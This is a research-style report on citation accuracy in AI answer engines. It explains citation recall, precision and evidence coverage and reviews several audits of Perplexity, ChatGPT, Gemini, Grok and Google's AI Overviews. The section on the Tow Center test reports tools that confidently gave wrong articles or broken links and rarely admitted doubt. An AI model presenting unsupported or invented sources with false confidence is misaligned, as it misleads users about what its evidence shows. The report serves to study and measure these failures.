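# Empirical Studies of Citation Accuracy and Source Selection in Generative Search Engines

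## How answer engines cite sources, and the ways a citation can fail

An answer engine, which researchers also call a generative search engine, searches the web for material on a user's question and writes an answer with links to web pages. Examples include Perplexity; chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with search switched on; and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its ordinary search results. Unlike an ordinary search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, an answer engine also reads the pages itself. The links are the user's main way to check how well it did so.

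Most research on answer engines' citations either checks whether the cited pages support the answer or records which websites are cited. Both approaches start from the answer, so they can't easily reveal evidence it leaves out. An answer can cite real pages and describe each one correctly but still misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

### From a question to a linked answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells. ChatGPT first rewrites the question. It might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting the first results, a narrower query about one of the drugs, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". In its guide for website owners, Google calls its version of this step query fan-out. A question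 about a lawn full of weeds might produce simultaneous queries on herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention.

Answer engines can change a user's question substantially when they rewrite it as a search query. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, read the traces that ChatGPT's server sends to the browser while it works. They asked 80 questions, half of them in Chinese, 20 times each, using the fast "Instant" settings of ChatGPT 5.3 and 5.5. The engine never searched for the user's exact wording in the runs whose queries they could see, and it searched only in English in about two thirds of the runs on Chinese questions. A report available only in Chinese would have had little chance of being found in those runs, however good it was.

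The next step is retrieval. In the formal model in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), the answer engine turns a question into a set of queries q₁, …, qₙ, and each query returns the top k results by the search engine's own ranking. Together these results form the pool S of candidate pages, which the answer engine may or may not go on to cite. For the CCR8 question, the pool might hold company announcements, journal articles and conference reports. Some limits on the pool don't depend on the question. Google shows a page in its generative features only if the page is in its index and can appear there with a snippet, and only if the site is included in those features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. The engine may also skip retrieval. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation,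 Claude answers without searching when a request draws on stable knowledge such as established facts, so it could miss a recent trial that overturned an established fact.

The engine then selects sources from the pool. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes "sources", the complete list of URLs the model consulted, from inline citations, which show only the most relevant ones. The list of sources is often longer than the list of citations, and Jiang and colleagues counted the difference in ChatGPT's traces. The engine also selects material within pages. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the search results before they reach the model's context. In the formal model, a language model writes the answer from summaries of the sources. In both cases, the model writes the answer without the material that the filter or summary left out.

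In the writing step, an answer engine produces sentences and attaches citations to them. The experiments in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) use an unusually strict prompt for this step. It requires a citation after every sentence, and the cited results must support all the information in that sentence. It also calls for a comprehensive answer that avoids irrelevant results.

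The last step is displaying the citations, which engines do differently. In Google's documentation for Gemini, a citation links a passage of the answer to a web address. In an answer about the 2024 European football championship, for example, the sentence naming Spain as the winner links to Al Jazeera and the next sentence links to UEFA. Claude's citations include up to 150 characters of the cited page. ChatGPT has a Sources button that opens a list of the cited pages mixed with other relevant links. xAI's *Citations*, the documentation for the company's search agent, uses the word for every address the agent came across, whether or not the agent used it, and treats "inline citations" as a separate category. Researchers who count citations therefore have to decide which of these lists to count. The way they extract citations also varies by engine. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*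 (2026), researchers could read Perplexity's citations from a structured field but had to parse Gemini's out of its responses.

These steps can repeat. Jiang and colleagues also traced the slower "Thinking" setting of ChatGPT 5.4 on a smaller set of 30 questions and found an average of 3.2 rounds of searching per answer. Later rounds were narrower, with the share of queries restricted to particular websites rising from 25.1% in the first round to 54.7% afterwards. If early results shape later queries, as OpenAI's example suggests, the engine may never search specifically for a CCR8 drug that was missing from the first round's results.

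### Fabrication, misattribution and unsupported claims

Fabrication is citing a page, paper or quotation that does not exist. It happens in the writing step, when the model generates a plausible reference instead of taking one from the candidate pool. The formal model rules out fabricated links because it draws every sentence's citations from S. At least some practice is consistent with this. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined 90 days of daily answers to commercial questions about home internet and business software, and found that every page ChatGPT cited was one that its own search had retrieved. Drawing links from S does not prevent an answer from attaching an invented quotation to a real link, or from naming an invented paper without linking to it.

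Misattribution is crediting real content to the wrong page, author or publisher. It usually happens when the model writes the answer and attaches a link to the wrong sentence or the wrong name to a finding. The engine may also credit the wrong site because its search returned a copy of a newspaper article and missed the original.

A claim is unsupported when the pages cited for it do not back it up, and this failure also arises when the engine writes its answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Liu, Zhang and Liang, gives an example in which an engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and linked to a NASA page. That page reported the first time researchers had used Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists. Liu and colleagues distinguish verifiability from factuality. A true claim can lack support in the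 cited page, and a page that is wrong can fully support a false claim.

They also defined the two measures on which much of the later work relies. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Every statement about the external world counts, even an obvious one, and a statement with no citation fails. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to:

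citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that partly support their statement, provided that the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. For example, the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels" might cite one page that supports the claim about cardiovascular health and another that supports the claim about cholesterol. Both citations count because together they support the whole sentence.

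Recall and precision can differ widely. In a schematic example from Liu and colleagues, an answer makes three statements with eight citations, and each statement has exactly one citation that fully supports it. Recall is 3/3, or 100%, but precision is 3/8, or 37.5%, because the other five citations do not fully support their statements. Recall is calculated over the answer's statements and precision over its citations, so neither measure accounts for evidence that the answer never mentions.

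### Omission

An omission occurs when relevant evidence was available but is missing from the answer. This can happen at any step, and omissions can be divided into three kinds by the last step the evidence reached.

**Evidence never retrieved.** An engine can miss relevant evidence because of how it rewrote the question, because the page was ineligible or ranked too low, or because it ran no search. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges two conditions that make this failure more likely. Answers in AI Mode, the company's conversational search feature, may reflect an imbalance on the web if the vast majority of available information represents one view, and they may differ with the framing of the question, as between "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". Once the search has missed something, the later steps can supply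 it only from what the model learned in training.

**Evidence retrieved but not cited.** An uncited page does not by itself prove an omission, because a cited page may contain the same evidence. If a press release and a journal article report the same trial, an answer that cites the article loses little by leaving out the release. The proper unit to count is therefore the piece of evidence, which a count of pages only approximates.

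An answer can cite a page for one finding and leave out another finding or caveat on the same page. For example, a paper might report that a drug relieved pain at three months but that the benefit had gone by twelve. An answer that cites the paper only for the first result would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim. A cited page may contribute as little as half a sentence to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) makes the underlying distinction between an engine selecting a page as a citation and that page influencing the answer.

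OpenAI warns users on its help page that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This check helps against unsupported claims but not against the first two kinds of omission, because the missing evidence is not on the page the user opens.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses "Omitted" differently, to label a claim that appears in the answer but is not addressed by any cited page. This report calls such a claim unsupported.

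Summaries are useful largely because they leave things out, so an answer engine is not at fault for omitting an off-topic page, a duplicate, spam or a badly run trial. Calling an omission a failure requires a judgement that the missing evidence was relevant and good enough to include. Evidence coverage, the share of a defined set of relevant evidence that an answer reports, makes that judgement explicit because someone has to define the set first. Anyone who disputes a low score can reasonably begin by disputing the set.

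Omission is selective when it depends on which side the evidence supports rather than on its relevance or quality. For example, an engine omits selectively if it reports favourable trials of a treatment more often than unfavourable ones of equal relevance and quality, but not if it drops both at the same rate to save space, even if it leaves out a lot. Selective omission doesn't require a motive, since a rewritten query containing the word "benefits" could be enough to cause it.

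### An invented example with five trials

In a hypothetical case, five trials of equal size and quality have tested a treatment. Trials A and B found that it worked, while trials C, D and E found no effect. A user asks an answer engine whether the treatment works, and it accurately states that trial A found an improvement and that trial B found an improvement, linking each statement to the trial it describes.

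| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 2 of 2 statements fully supported | 100% |
| Citation precision | 2 of 2 citations support their statement | 100% |
| Evidence coverage | 2 of 5 trials reported | 40% |
| Coverage of the positive trials | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Coverage of the null trials | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The user comes away believing that the trials favour the treatment, when most of them found no effect, even though the answer contains no fabrication, misattribution or unsupported claim. Adding a third sentence that correctly reports the null trials, with a link to each, would raise coverage to 100% but leave recall (3 of 3) and precision (5 of 5) unchanged. If the links did not fully support that sentence, recall would drop to 2 of 3. A developer who tuned an engine only on recall and precision would therefore gain nothing by including the null trials and would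 run a small risk of a lower score.

Total coverage also can't show whether an answer is one-sided. An answer that reported trials A and C, one from each side, would score 40%, the same as the one-sided answer. Only coverage measured separately for each side distinguishes the two.

Even with this split, a single answer does not establish selective omission. An engine choosing two of the five trials at random would choose A and B one time in ten. If A and B appeared in run after run, chance would no longer be a good explanation, but the engine could be selecting them for their results or for something correlated with those results, such as more prominent web pages. The answer also does not show whether the search missed C, D and E or the engine retrieved their pages and did not use them. Trial B's own paper may discuss all three, in which case the engine had the evidence on a page that it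 cited.

Different research designs can detect different failures:

| Research design | Failures it can detect | Reach on omission |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against the cited pages | Unsupported claims, dead or invented links | Caveats left out of cited pages, if the checker looks for them |
| Tests with a known source | Misattribution, fabrication | None |
| Answers graded by journalists | Unsupported claims, misattribution, missing context | Gaps that the grader happens to know about |
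| Counts of cited websites | None of the four directly | None without a list of what else was available |
| Cited sources compared with ordinary search results | Possible omission | Pages that a search would have shown, with the cause unknown |
| Logs of retrieved pages | Evidence retrieved but not cited | Needs a judgement of each page's relevance |
| Answers compared with a complete set of evidence | Omission of all three kinds | Measures coverage, but needs a log to locate the step |
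| Experiments that change the question or the evidence | Selective omission | Can test whether the side taken changes what the answer includes |

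## Checking claims against the pages cited for them

A researcher can test an answer engine's citations by opening the cited pages and checking whether they support the answer. The researcher has to decide how to divide the answer into claims, which pages count as evidence for each claim, and how much support is enough. These decisions greatly affect the results. The overall failure rates in the audits below range from 11% to 58%, and both figures come from the same set of answers.

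### Four engines checked by hand

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither provided in-line citations at the time. Each engine received 1,450 questions from 12 sets. The questions included old Google searches, how-to queries, debate questions that a language model had written, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. One set came from new posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers sent each post to the engines within five minutes, before search engines could index it.

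The researchers recruited the 34 annotators online and screened them with a qualifying test. The annotators first read each answer without its citations and rated how fluent and helpful it was. They then set aside any sentence that made no statement about the external world, such as a question to the user. Finally, they opened the cited pages and judged whether each gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. Each answer took about four minutes. Three annotators judged a random sample of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

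| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, the citations fully supported only about half of the statements. Much of the shortfall comes from YouChat, which often gave no citations. Recall averaged 65.0% across the other three engines. Recall also depended on the question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia but 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when no retrieved page answers the question directly, the engine makes statements that it can't support.

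They also found that the engines whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the worst citations. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.53 with citation recall and −0.96 with citation precision. Both values can be reproduced from the four rows of the table, so each is based on four data points. Without YouChat, the correlation for recall reverses to about +0.96, while the one for precision only weakens to about −0.92. The precision finding is therefore more robust, but it compares whole engines and does not establish that the more useful-looking answers from any one engine have worse citations.

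Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to copying. When an engine repeats a page's words, the page usually supports the resulting sentence, whether or not it answers the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution, and both citations fully supported their sentences. YouChat wrote a relevant paragraph about society but cited nothing. Judged by citation recall and precision, Bing Chat's answer was much better, although it didn't address society.

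These figures are for products from more than three years ago, so we can infer little from them about current engines. The measures remain more useful, but they require four minutes of human work per answer, which is too slow for a large audit. More recent studies have therefore used automatic graders.

### AI Overviews on difficult test questions

The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and February 2026 at the request of The New York Times. Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that each round covered 4,326 searches. The questions came from SimpleQA, a language-model test that OpenAI built from short factual questions with known answers.

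Oumi's software entered each question into Google, saved the AI Overview and followed its citations. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the answers in which every link did so and every passage could be found. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare each answer with the known one, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked passages supported each claim.

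Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not completely support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the two measures gives the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported:

October 2025: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%

February 2026: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

Oumi reports 39% for the second round, and rounding can explain the difference. Users in February were more likely than users in October to get a right answer, but less likely to get one that the links fully confirmed.

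The cited pages can also fail to help a user catch an error. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. Of the three pages the overview cited, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors. A wrong entry in the answer key could cause a correct AI Overview to be marked wrong, so the objection applies to the accuracy figures of 85% and 91%. It matters less for the increase between them, because both rounds used the same key, and even less for the findings on support. HallOumi++ checked claims against the linked passages, and the key only determined which answers counted as correct. Google prefers its own SimpleQA Verified, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter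 of the questions. Oumi replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. This comparison tested models rather than AI Overviews, but it suggests that errors in the key do not explain most of the wrong answers.

Google's other objection, that the questions don't reflect what people search for, is harder to dismiss. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026), OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed and designed the test for models without web access. A 9% error rate on such questions can't be used as the rate for ordinary searches. The newspaper nevertheless applied it to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate also requires every search to produce an AI Overview, but only 13.7%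 did in the sample of trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 7 million an hour, and even this figure uses the error rate for difficult questions.

Unrepresentative questions do not explain why support got worse, however, because Oumi compared the two rounds on questions for which it had usable answers both times. The decline could instead be partly due to Oumi checking only the linked passages. A claim supported two paragraphs further down the page would count as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that it cannot know exactly what text Google gives to Gemini. If the newer model draws more on the rest of the page, the measured rate of unsupported claims would rise even if the cited pages supported the answers as well as before. The 56% is best read as the share of correct answers that the linked passages do not fully support. Oumi did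 not test whether the whole pages support them.

### AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu and colleagues used people's real searches and checked claims against whole pages. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran each one in a browser with no history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into atomic claims, meaning single facts that make sense on their own. For example, an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft yielded 13 claims, including one that gave the dates and the city and another that gave the starting time of the first round.

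The same model compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels. Xu and colleagues excluded 80 overviews that yielded no claims and 12 that cited only social media, which left 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages directly support the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
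| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a flyby) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses the claim | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella 2026 | 6,840 | 7.0% |

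The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent. That figure depends partly on which labels they count as inconsistent. They count the Oscars example as consistent, although the page that gave the finishing time was about the previous year's ceremony. Accepting only clear support would raise the figure to 15.4%.

Other features of the method push the rate up. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, so a claim supported only by a Facebook post would look unsupported. To see how much this could matter, they counted the claims labelled incorrect or omitted in overviews that cited at least one such platform, and found 5,658. If the missing pages supported all of them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

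That is probably too generous to Google, even as a best case. A cited page already contradicts each "incorrect" claim, and under the study's labels another page supporting it would only make it "ambiguous", which still counts as inconsistent. Only the "omitted" claims could become consistent. They account for about 4,230 of the 5,658 inconsistent claims, and counting them all as consistent gives a minimum inconsistency rate of about 6.7%.

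Timing is another problem. Google can take a temperature or a chance of rain from a live weather feed, and the number had changed by the time the researchers collected the cited page, often hours or days later. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48.2% of claims were consistent. School closure announcements caused similar trouble on a smaller scale. After Xu and colleagues removed the live queries they could identify in three other categories, the share of consistent claims was between 85.9% and 94.8% in every category except climate, with health the highest.

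Figures that an engine calculates itself are also hard to check, because they may not appear on any cited page. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One question asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), a Turkish news report on the test, Gemini answered 12,210 on 4 August. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and so had wrongly included the arrivals of 1 August. Full Fact was testing whether answers were accurate, consistent and up to date, and did not compare claims with cited pages. A checker that did so could find both original numbers on official pages but not the result,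 and would need to redo the calculation to tell whether it was sound.

AI Overviews cite more credible websites on average than the ordinary results beside them, but Xu and colleagues conclude that a source's credibility is largely independent of how well it supports the claim. An engine can misreport an excellent newspaper or accurately repeat a poor blog, so rating the website can't replace checking the claim. There may still be some connection, since claims about health, politics and science are the best supported and their sources also score slightly above average for credibility.

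### How reliable the automatic graders are

An automatic grader can make the same kinds of mistakes as the engine it is checking, so Xu and colleagues had two people examine both stages of their process.

For the first stage, the annotators reviewed the claims the model had extracted from 100 random overviews. Of 1,379 claims, only 24 broke the rules, for example by combining two facts or by making no sense out of context, and the model had invented none. But it had missed 273 facts, about one in six, including at least one in 62 of the 100 overviews. In the paper's NFL example, the overview says that ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes will broadcast the draft, but the list of claims omits ESPN. The 11.0% therefore covers only the facts that the model extracted. If the missed facts are less well supported than the others, the true rate is higher.

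For the second stage, the annotators reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The two wrong verdicts were both too lenient. All 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted" were right, so the model does not seem to fail claims wrongly. Its approvals are harder to assess from such a small sample. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts was wrong, and that label covers 82,933 claims. An error rate of 5% would affect about 4,100 of them, compared with 10,816 inconsistent claims in the whole study. How much this would change the 11.0% depends on the correct labels, because a "clear" claim that should have been "vague" still counts as consistent. The annotators also worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, so they too could have missed a conflicting passage on another cited page.

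Oumi published much less evidence that its grader is accurate. A person checked the model's judgements on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This sample is small, and it doesn't show how the grader handles inaccurate overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such models and promotes them in the same post. Its result may still be right, but the grader in the study by Xu and colleagues is better supported.

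### Why the rates differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Four engines, early 2023 | AI Overviews, October 2025 and February 2026 | AI Overviews, March and April 2026 |
| Questions | Mixture of 12 sets | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches |
| Evidence for a claim | Pages attached to that sentence | Linked passages | Full text of all cited pages, without social media |
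| Grader | People | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Failures by statement or claim | 48.5% | 33% | 11.0% |
| Failures by answer | Not reported | 56% of correct answers (February) | 58.1% |

The two studies of AI Overviews ran within a few months of each other, yet Oumi found three times as many unsupported claims. One likely reason is that Oumi searched only the passages the links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched everything on the cited pages, and the median overview cited eight pages. Oumi also used SimpleQA questions, which may ask for an obscure date that few pages mention, whereas the trending searches used by Xu and colleagues usually concern something that many websites have just covered. The gap would probably be wider if Xu and colleagues had been able to read social media pages, because excluding them makes their rate of unsupported claims look worse.

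Because Xu and colleagues pool all the cited pages, their method cannot detect misplaced links, which are a nuisance to readers who click on them. For example, an answer might cite a newspaper for one sentence and a government website for the next, but with the links swapped. Xu and colleagues would count both sentences as consistent because the support is somewhere among the cited pages, whereas Liu and colleagues would count both as failures because neither is supported by the page linked to it.

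Checking smaller units of text also lets an answer keep credit for the parts that the cited pages support. One sentence in the NFL overview gives the dates and city of the draft and then names two venues for the main events. If the pages supported everything except the venues, Liu and colleagues would count the whole sentence as one failed statement out of one. Xu and colleagues split the sentence into two claims, so they would record one failure out of two.

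Counting whole answers has the opposite effect, because a single bad claim is enough to fail an answer. The average overview in the study by Xu and colleagues had about 13 claims. If each had an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim would be:

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 78%

The actual figure was 58.1%, since 41.9% of overviews had no unsupported claim. One reason it wasn't higher is that unsupported claims cluster. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 of those none did. If 20 unsupported claims appear in the same overview, they affect one overview instead of 20. Overviews also ranged from 0 to 64 claims, and the shorter ones had fewer chances to include an unsupported claim.

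This is how one set of answers can give both 11% and 58%. The 11% figure matters more to a user who relies on a single fact from an AI Overview, while the 58% figure matters more to one who copies out the whole overview.

Counting by answer can also make different results look alike. Oumi found unsupported claims in 56% of answers, and Xu and colleagues found them in 58.1%, but the shares of individual claims that were unsupported were 33% and 11.0%. The similar figures by answer therefore don't show that the two studies agree. Shorter answers in Oumi's study would explain the pattern. If a third of claims are unsupported, an answer with two independent claims has about a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Oumi doesn't report the number of claims per answer, so this explanation is a guess.

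### Perfect scores and missing evidence

All these checks compare an answer only with the pages it cites, so the one-sided answer in the earlier five-trial example got perfect scores.

Scoring by whole answer also favours shorter answers. At the 11% error rate, again treating errors as independent, an answer with 13 claims has a 22% chance of being fully supported, compared with 70% for an answer with three. A developer could therefore raise the score by shortening answers, without improving how the engine uses its sources. Declining to answer also carries no penalty. In 2023, NeevaAI gave no response to 22.7% of the questions, and its recall and precision cover only the questions it answered.

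A claim check can catch an omission if the engine turns it into a false statement. A user asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and an AI Overview linked to the organisation's website but stated that there was no record of his induction. The website lists him among its 165 inductees, so the cited page contradicts the claim. If the user had asked for a list of notable inductees and the overview had omitted Ma, the cited page could have fully supported every name on the list, and the check would have found no error.

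Recall and precision also do not measure whether an answer to a disputed question is balanced. Liu and colleagues found that the engines could give balanced answers to popular debate questions by copying lists of pros and cons from web pages.

Judging the quality of the cited sources doesn't close the gap. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The third is demanding because it involves the study's design, date and population. But all three concern only the sources that the answer cites.

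The tools that Xu and colleagues built could detect some omissions if someone ran them in reverse. A model would extract the claims from each cited page, and a grader would check which of them the answer reports. That could reveal when an answer omits a caveat from a cited page, but not when the engine never retrieved a page or retrieved it without citing it.

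## Tests with a known source, and answers graded by journalists

Researchers who check claims against cited pages can disagree about how much support is enough. A known-source test avoids most of that disagreement. The researcher starts with an article, or a fact taken from one, and asks the answer engine to find the article, so a link to an unrelated article is plainly wrong. Oumi's test of AI Overviews used only part of this design, since it had the correct answers but not the correct source pages.

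Known-source tests can't measure whether an answer covers the relevant evidence, because the researcher decides in advance that one page holds the answer. Journalists who grade whole answers can notice missing evidence, but they have to rely on their own judgement of what an answer should include.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a large test of this kind in February 2025 and published it the next month in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools were ChatGPT Search, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2, a beta version of Grok 3,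 and the free and paid versions of Perplexity. The researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article among Google's first three results, so an ordinary search would have found any article that a tool missed.

The researchers then checked by hand whether each tool had named the right article and publisher and given the right URL. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for Grok 3.

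Many of the errors were bad links. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages. Grok 3 gave 154 such links in 200 queries, often for articles it had identified correctly, so its 94% error rate probably reflects bad links as well as misidentified articles. An error page doesn't always show whether an address was invented or used to work, but either was a failure in this test because the researchers had the working address.

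A looser test also turned up bad links. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent September 2025 asking seven chatbots for Québec's five most important news events of the day, with a link to an article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and 142 of those matched the chatbot's summary.

Other links in the Tow Center test worked but led to a copy. The paid version of Perplexity cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten queries, although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. A faithful copy supports a claim as well as the original does, so these links would have passed the claim checks in the previous section. In a known-source test, researchers can identify the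 copies because they know who published the article first.

The tools rarely admitted that they could not find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception and declined more queries than it answered. Grok 3 and the paid version of Perplexity gave more correct answers than their free equivalents, but also more wrong ones. Both counts can rise when a tool declines less often. For example, a tool that cut its refusals from 60 to 10 in 200 queries could gain 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones. A refusal gives users none of the evidence, but they can see that it is missing.

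Few people use an answer engine to identify a quotation, and the task may be unusually hard for these tools. Pasting an excerpt into Google searches for its exact words. When ChatGPT rewrites the question before searching, it could remove the wording that identifies the article. The Tow Center did not test this explanation. It also ran each query only once, and its researchers expected a second run to produce different answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its daily chatbot test, is named for this kind of inconsistency.

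### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary task in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC News services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day. One Hindi question was about when and where on VIP Road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed. The wrong options were deliberately close to the truth, such as a slightly different number or the right quotation from the wrong person. Six models answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on and instructions to cite any sources they used.

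| Model | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These scores are far higher than the Tow Center's, but the tests differ too much for the gap to measure a year's progress. The Tow Center required one particular page, while Suzgun and colleagues accepted the right fact from any source and listed the right answer among five options. When they repeated the test for one day without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. A correct choice also doesn't prove that the model found the article. With search switched off, the models still answered 51% to 61% of the English questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

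Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the languages but 79.3% in Hindi, and every model did worst in Hindi. The models could write and reason in Hindi, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English sources gave 10–12%. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of the citations.

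Two features of the study may exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which the models did worse on in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, and did not repeat the test from India.

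The models seldom linked to the article a question was based on. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. Suzgun and colleagues could not trace Gemini's citations as precisely because Gemini returned redirect addresses that hid the destination. They attribute the differences partly to the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, which some companies may respect more than others. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions correctly but almost never cited the BBC, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere or inferred them. How often a model cites the original article therefore reflects its access to the BBC as much as its accuracy.

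### Why citation counts do not track accuracy

In the table above, Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest citation rate but the third-highest accuracy, while GPT-5 has the second-highest citation rate but ranks fifth for accuracy. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy is 0.31, which Suzgun and colleagues found was not statistically significant. With only six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real relationship. Citation rates and accuracy are both lower in Hindi, where models cited something in 86% of answers, compared with about 94% in English, French and Turkish. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that a poor search causes both problems.

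The analysis of errors gives a better reason to distrust citation counts. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing adequate. In 32.7%, the engine had answered from a page on the right subject but with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. These shares are approximate, since all three models assigned the same cause to just 54.5% of the errors, but failed searches clearly outnumber misreadings.

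An answer that takes the 10–12% figure from an English maritime report and links to that report has perfect citation recall and precision. It still counts as wrong because the question was about the 7% figure in the BBC's article, and counting links can't detect that error.

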